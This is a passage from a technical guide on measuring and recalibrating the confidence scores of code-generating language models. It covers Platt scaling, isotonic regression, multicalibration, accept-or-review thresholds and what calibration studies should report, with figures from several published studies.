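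The condition is also stricter than it looks, because ordinary weak tests can break code-test calibration even when every test is correct. The probabilities on the left add up to 1 across all the behaviours a program could have, so those on the right must too. This means that a test suite must accept exactly one behaviour on average. Suppose a model writes `first_max` 60% of the time and `from_zero` the other 40%, and all its tests use lists of positive numbers with the right answers. Both programs pass every suite, so the right side is 1 for each and the condition fails.

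Menet and colleagues conclude that current models lack code-test calibration, but their evidence is indirect. They had three open models write ten programs and ten test suites for each task, then picked one program either by its agreement with the others or by its results on the tests. With perfect code-test calibration, the two methods should do equally well, but choosing by tests consistently did better. On a set of quantum-programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's programs were correct 42.0% of the time when chosen at random, up to 47.7% when chosen by agreement, and up to 54.1% when chosen by tests. The gap between the two methods does not measure how far apart the two probabilities are, and some of it may come from estimating them with only ten samples.

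The idea matters for labelling because researchers without a benchmark may let a model write the tests. If they then use agreement between the same model's programs as the confidence score, a reliability diagram compares the two sides of the equation above. A perfect diagonal would show that the model's programs and tests are consistent with each other, but not that the programs work.

How well a model's own tests substitute for official ones depends partly on the task description. Menet and colleagues had Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, using either the official tests or tests it wrote itself. On the hardest BigCodeBench tasks, its final success rate was 31 points lower with its own tests than with the official ones. On LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, the two rates were almost the same. Labels based on model-written tests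 are therefore less risky when the task description includes worked examples.

### Passing the tests as the target

A researcher could argue that calibration measured against test results needs no correction. Calibration requires only an event that either happens or doesn't, such as passing a particular test suite. This event is easy to check, and other researchers can reproduce the result if the tests are reliable. Estimating calibration against true correctness requires the tests' error rates, which are themselves uncertain, so a corrected result may be less accurate than the original.

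The reply is right as a matter of definition. GPT-3.5's scores overestimate the probability of passing DyPyBench's tests, and that remains true even if the tests are bad. A forecast of test results can also be useful. For example, a team whose full test suite takes hours could use it to decide which changes to test first.

A calibrated probability of passing the tests can mislead a developer who uses it to decide whether code works. In the earlier example, a review takes 10 minutes and a missed bug wastes 100, so skipping the review saves time only if the program has more than a 90% chance of being correct. A program might have a perfectly calibrated 92% chance of passing the tests. If half of all incorrect programs pass and no correct ones fail, its chance of being correct is $(0.92 - 0.5)/0.5 = 84\%$. Skipping the review then wastes 16 minutes on average, more than the 10 minutes the review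 takes. Under these assumptions, skipping saves time only when the pass probability is above 95%.

The model also has to be forecasting the event that the researcher scores. A model asked whether its patch fixes the issue cannot be expected to account for a test that requires a function name nobody mentioned. Scoring its answer against that test therefore does not measure overconfidence about the fix. The researcher should either ask whether the patch will pass the test suite or use labels that more closely match the original question.

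A study can legitimately measure calibration against test results if it names the test suite and asks the model how likely its code is to pass that suite. Most readers will want to know something else, such as whether the code does what they asked or whether a maintainer would merge it. METR's adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the pass rates on the same benchmark, so confidence scores that matched the pass rates would overestimate the chance of a merge by about 24 points on average.

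## Recalibrating, checking usefulness and reporting

If confidence scores overestimate the chance of a merge by 24 points on average, the crudest fix is to subtract 24 points from every score. Recalibration instead uses programs that already have labels to fit a function from raw scores to the share correct, then applies that function to the scores of new programs. The meaning of the new scores depends on what the labels measure, so a function fitted to test results estimates the probability of passing the tests.

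### Platt scaling

Platt scaling passes the raw score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Some studies use the logarithm of the score instead of $s$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the labelled programs into a fitting set and a test set.
2. On the fitting set, choose $a$ and $b$ to minimise $-\sum_i [\,y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\,]$, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.
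3. Fix $a$ and $b$, adjust the scores in the test set, and compute every measure there.

For the ten programs from the first section, the fit gives $a = 2.03$ and $b = -1.42$. It changes a score of 0.9 to 0.6 and a score of 0.5 to 0.4, which are the shares of programs with those scores that were correct. A new program with a score of 0.7 would get 0.5. ECE on the ten programs is now zero, but this is not evidence that recalibration worked, because two parameters can match any two shares strictly between 0 and 1, including shares produced by luck. Step 3 therefore needs separate data.

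Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Spiess and colleagues fitted the curve on a random four fifths of each dataset, applied it to the remaining fifth, and rotated until every program had an adjusted score. If the data include several programs per task, all the programs for a given task should go in the same part, or the curve will be tested on tasks it was fitted on.

Spiess and colleagues also checked how many labels the method needs. They drew 500 samples of each of various sizes, fitted the curve to each sample and tested it on the rest. It could take more than 64 labels to get positive skill and a lower ECE, and the results kept improving as the number of labels rose into the hundreds.

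A base rate $r$ estimated from $n$ labels has a variance of $r(1-r)/n$, and using the estimate in place of the true rate adds that much to the Brier score on average. Dividing by the reference score $r(1-r)$ gives a loss of skill of $1/n$. Estimating a second parameter loses about as much again, so fitting both to 64 labels would lower skill by about 0.03, a large loss for a score whose skill would otherwise be 0.07.

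### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the fitting set:

1. Sort the programs by raw score, and start with each program's label as its estimate.
2. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, merge the two groups and give them their average.
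3. Repeat until no estimate is lower than the one before it.

Suppose six programs, in order of score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so both are replaced by their average, 1/2. The fourth label is below 1/2, so it is averaged with them, giving 1/3. The final estimates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

The function now outputs certainty based on only two programs. Spiess and colleagues avoided isotonic regression because it can overfit this way and some of their datasets had only a few hundred examples. On MBPP+, where each fit had about 300 labels, Rathnasuriya and Yang got a Brier score of 0.253 for CodeLlama's average token probability with isotonic regression and 0.248 with Platt scaling. On mathematics questions, however, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most.

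### How a low ECE can mislead

If a score carries no information about correctness, the best Platt scaling can do is set $a$ to 0 and choose $b$ so that every program gets the base rate as its confidence. All the programs then fall into one bin, where confidence equals the share correct, so ECE is close to zero even though the score is useless for telling programs apart. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse".

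The Brier score shows what recalibration can and cannot change. If all the programs in bin $m$ have the same score $p_m$, a share $c_m$ of them are correct, and the bin holds a share $w_m$ of all programs, then

$$B = \sum_m w_m (p_m - c_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m w_m (c_m - r)^2 \;+\; r(1-r).$$

The first sum is miscalibration, which a good fit can reduce to zero. The second measures how much the share of correct programs differs between bins, and relabelling the bins does not change it. For the ten programs, the terms give $0.05 - 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29$. Removing the 0.05 leaves a skill of $0.01/0.25 = 0.04$, and no rescaling of these two scores can raise it further.

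Spiess and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but skill measured against test results never exceeded 0.15. They tried 65 combinations of model, score and dataset, excluding a baseline that used only code length, and just 18 reached a skill of 0.05. After scaling, these more informative combinations had an average ECE of 0.05, slightly worse than the overall average.

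A large fall in the Brier score can mislead in the same way. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Rathnasuriya and Yang's Platt scaling cut the Brier score of the average token probability from 0.459 to 0.248. Always predicting 46%, the model's pass rate, also gives 0.248, and the skill was about 0.001. On BigCodeBench the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, again with a skill of about 0.001. The raw scores there were about 95%, but only 6.5% of programs passed, so almost any correction to their level would have looked like a large improvement. The highest skill Rathnasuriya and Yang found for any model and score on either benchmark was 0.041.

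Lin and colleagues add a check called bin coverage, which counts how many of ten equal bins contain any adjusted scores. They discard the ECE if only one bin does. In one case from their data, the worse score had the lower ECE. For bug fixes by Llama-3.1-8B, labelled by exact match, the adjusted average token probability had an ECE of 0.03 and covered two bins, while the lowest token probability had an ECE of 0.05 and covered nine. The Brier scores imply a skill of about 0.05 for the average and 0.28 for the lowest. Coverage alone is weak evidence that a score is useful, since random numbers would cover all ten bins, but it takes seconds to compute and detects the worst collapses.

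### Moving a fitted curve to another task

A team without labels for its own task can sometimes borrow a recalibration curve from a similar task. Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to GPT-3.5's normalised probability of "True" on HumanEval and applied it to MBPP, then did the reverse. Average skill was 0.12, compared with 0.14 when the fitting and test data came from the same benchmark.

Recalibration failed badly when a curve fitted on one kind of task was applied to another. A curve fitted to the product of token probabilities on line completion lowered average skill on the two function-writing benchmarks from 0.12 to −1.28 and raised ECE from 0.08 to 0.54. Single lines with a product near zero would probably fail, but whole functions have products near zero simply because they are long. The curve therefore gave the functions low probabilities of being correct, although 65% to 72%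 of them passed.

Platt scaling can leave scores poorly calibrated even when the fitting and test data are nominally for the same task. Lin and colleagues studied edits that respond to a code reviewer's comment. They fitted the scaling on 1,917 older reviews that a language model had filtered for quality, and tested it on 900 hand-curated reviews that a model had reworded. After scaling, CodeLlama-70B's lowest token probability had an ECE of 0.21 against exact match and a skill of about zero. On bug fixes, where the fitting and test data came from the same benchmark, ECE was 0.04 and skill was roughly 0.17. Across the models, the scores ranked the review edits about as well as the bug fixes, so the fitted curve probably set the probabilities for review edits too high or too low overall.

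A sample of 100 fresh labels is enough to detect a curve that is off by 20 or 50 points, because it gives the share of correct outputs to within about ten points. A new version of the model also needs a new check. Instruction tuning changed DeepSeek-Coder's confidence from slightly misleading to slightly informative, so a curve fitted before the tuning would have adjusted its confidence in the wrong direction.

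### Adding information with retrieved examples

Rescaling cannot add information, so a better score needs information from another source. Adding similar, labelled completions to the prompt raised the skill of GPT-3.5's "True" score on line completion from −0.15 to 0.08. Platt scaling then raised it to 0.15, with an ECE of 0.02. Without examples, or with random ones, the scaled score had a skill of zero.

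Spiess and colleagues used BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by shared words, to retrieve the similar completions. Some of the gain may come from flaws in the labels. Similar code often comes from the same project, so GPT-3.5 could infer from retrieved failures that a project has flaky tests, which would help it predict the label but not whether the line works.

### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for every kind of program in the sample. For example, 50 Python programs and 50 Rust programs might all have a raw score of 0.8, with 45 of the Python programs and 20 of the Rust programs correct. Ordinary recalibration changes 0.8 to 0.65, the overall share correct, which is 25 points too low for Python and 25 too high for Rust. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within each group as well, so the Python programs get 0.9 and the Rust programs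 0.4. Skill rises from 0 to 0.27 because the adjustment uses the language, which the raw score did not reflect.

*Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested this on 171,420 programs. Three open models (Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1) each wrote ten programs per problem for LiveCodeBench and two benchmarks that cover many programming languages, MultiPL-E and McEval. The study grouped programs by the complexity of the code or problem, code length and programming language, and one program could belong to several groups. All the programs for a problem, including its translations into other languages, stayed in the same part of the data.

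Three of the methods they compared work as follows:

- Group shifts add a constant $\lambda_g$ for every group that a program belongs to, giving $q = s + \sum_g \lambda_g\, g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A least-squares fit chooses the constants.
- Iterative histogram binning looks for the combination of group and score bin that contributes most to the squared error, shifts the scores there by their average error, and repeats.
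- Iterative linear binning searches in a similar way but uses wider ranges, such as all scores below 0.6, and fits a Platt-style curve within the chosen range. It stops when the Brier score on a separate validation set no longer improves.

The averages in this table cover the eight combinations of model and benchmark with usable results:

| Method | Average skill | Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS, LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek, McEval |
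|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.73 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.67 |
| Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Group shifts | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Iterative histogram binning | −0.30 | 0.23 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Iterative linear binning | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Iterative linear binning beat Platt scaling in all eight cases, by 0.20 on average (the abstract gives a gain of 0.37). Histogram binning did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight, probably largely because its stopping rule is loose and can leave a typical gap of 22 points even in a group that contains every program.

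The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, is less useful than it looks. Campos and colleagues note that this model mostly failed by producing no code at all. Groups based on code length would pick out those failures easily, but a developer can see an empty answer without a confidence score. The result for Qwen3-Coder is more convincing. With the empty answers removed, linear binning still had a skill of 0.42, while ordinary histogram binning, which ignores groups, had 0.28. (The ordinary method had the lower ECE, 0.050 compared with 0.069.)

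On McEval, grouping by language alone helped most and grouping by complexity alone helped least. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, the typical gap between confidence and share correct was about 75 points before adjustment, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 after linear binning. A 75-point gap means that most of the Rust programs failed. If some of the Rust tests were faulty, multicalibration would adjust for the faults as readily as for a real weakness of the model. McEval has only about 43 problems per language before any splitting, so the figures for a single language are rough.

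Lin and colleagues use an algorithm to find the groups. It clusters edits by their raw score and the content of the prompt and output, then fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster. This helped most with the review edits and less with repairs. They report the settings that did best on the calibration measures, which would overstate the method's benefit if they chose those settings on the test data.

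### Accepting only the most confident programs

A direct test of usefulness is to rank programs by confidence, keep the top 10% or 25%, and check whether a larger share of them are correct than in the full set. Ordinary recalibration cannot affect the result because, as Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Confidence*, a strictly increasing function preserves the order of the scores, so the same programs stay in the top 10%. In one of their experiments, models classified programs by type of defect, and isotonic regression cut the ECE of one uncertainty score from 72.13% to 0.10%, but that score still ranked predictions worse than the best alternatives. Adjustments by group can change the order because they shift the scores of Python and Rust programs by different amounts.

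Rathnasuriya and Yang found that keeping only the programs a model was most confident in raised the pass rate for some models. On MBPP+, QwenCoder's pass rate rose from 65.9% overall to 80.0% among the most confident quarter of its programs, but OpenCoder's fell from 71.2% to 67.4%. CodeLlama's pass rate of 65.8% among its most confident 10% is based on only 38 programs, of which 25 passed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 79%.

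On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident quarter of CodeLlama's programs passed, and neither did any of QwenCoder's 114 most confident programs (the top 10%). A random 114 of QwenCoder's programs would have included about nine that passed, and the chance of drawing none is below one in 1,000. With such a score, $a$ can become negative in Platt scaling, which reverses the ranking. This may be why the least likely tokens of these two models showed slight skill (about 0.02) after Platt scaling but none after isotonic regression. A negative $a$ is a warning that the score may be measuring something other than correctness.

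Teams can also respond to a low confidence score by having the model try again instead of sending the code for review. *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough* tested three such policies on small code models, and none reliably improved the results. *When to Answer and When to Defer* proposes sending uncertain cases to program analysis tools, which at least adds new evidence.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

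With a calibrated probability, the costs of a bug and of a review determine which programs to accept unread. Suppose a review takes $R$ minutes and catches a share $d$ of bugs, and a missed bug wastes $M$ minutes. Accepting a program with probability $p$ of being correct wastes $(1-p)M$ minutes on average. Reviewing it costs $R + (1-d)(1-p)M$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{dM}.$$

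The earlier example assumed a 10-minute review, a 100-minute bug and a perfect reviewer, which gave a threshold of 0.9. If the reviewer catches only 80% of bugs, the threshold falls to $1 - 10/80 = 0.875$, because a review saves less time on average.

In an example with 1,000 programs, 300 have a calibrated probability of 0.95 of being correct and the rest are below 0.875. Accepting one of the 300 loses 5 minutes on average and reviewing it takes 11, so accepting all 300 and reviewing the rest saves 1,800 minutes compared with reviewing everything. If only 80% of the 300 are correct, accepting one loses 20 minutes on average and reviewing it takes 14, so the same policy loses 1,800 minutes. A collapsed score that gives every program the base rate saves nothing compared with the better of reviewing everything or accepting everything.

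Skill limits how many programs can clear a threshold. For a calibrated score, skill equals the variance of the scores divided by $r(1-r)$. A third of GPT-3.5's lines passed on line completion, so a skill of 0.15 there means a standard deviation of about 0.18. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean, implies that at most about 10% of completions could score 0.875 or higher. The best score in Spiess and colleagues' line-completion experiments could therefore spare developers few reviews at that threshold, though it could still help them decide which lines to read most carefully.

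### What to report

A calibration study should report enough for readers to tell what its probabilities mean and whether anyone could use them. The following items cover most of this.

1. State what counts as correct. Name the version of the benchmark and its tests, the time limits, and the treatment of flaky tests and empty answers. Quote the question that the model answered if it stated its own confidence.
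2. Report the false-pass and false-fail rates from a blind audit of the labels, with the number of programs checked at each level of confidence.
3. Give the base rate and the numbers of programs and tasks.
4. Report skill and AUC alongside ECE, for raw and adjusted scores, with a plot of how the scores are distributed.
5. Describe the recalibration: where its labels came from, how many there were, how the data were split, and the fitted values of $a$ and $b$. If the score is meant for new projects, hold out whole projects.
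6. Give uncertainty intervals that resample tasks. Draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the programs for each one, recompute the measure, and repeat about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Rathnasuriya and Yang did this for the effect of instruction tuning on AUC. DeepSeek-Coder's gain of 0.13 had an interval from 0.04 to 0.21, while OpenCoder's change of −0.01 had one from −0.09 to 0.07, so only the first is clearly different from zero.
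7. Show the share correct among the most confident 10%, 25% and 50%, with counts, and the cost of at least one accept-or-review policy compared with reviewing everything and accepting everything.
8. Repeat the main results under a second label, such as stronger tests or a maintainer's decision, refitting the curve for each. As with the line completions, the same scores can have little skill under one label and much more under another.
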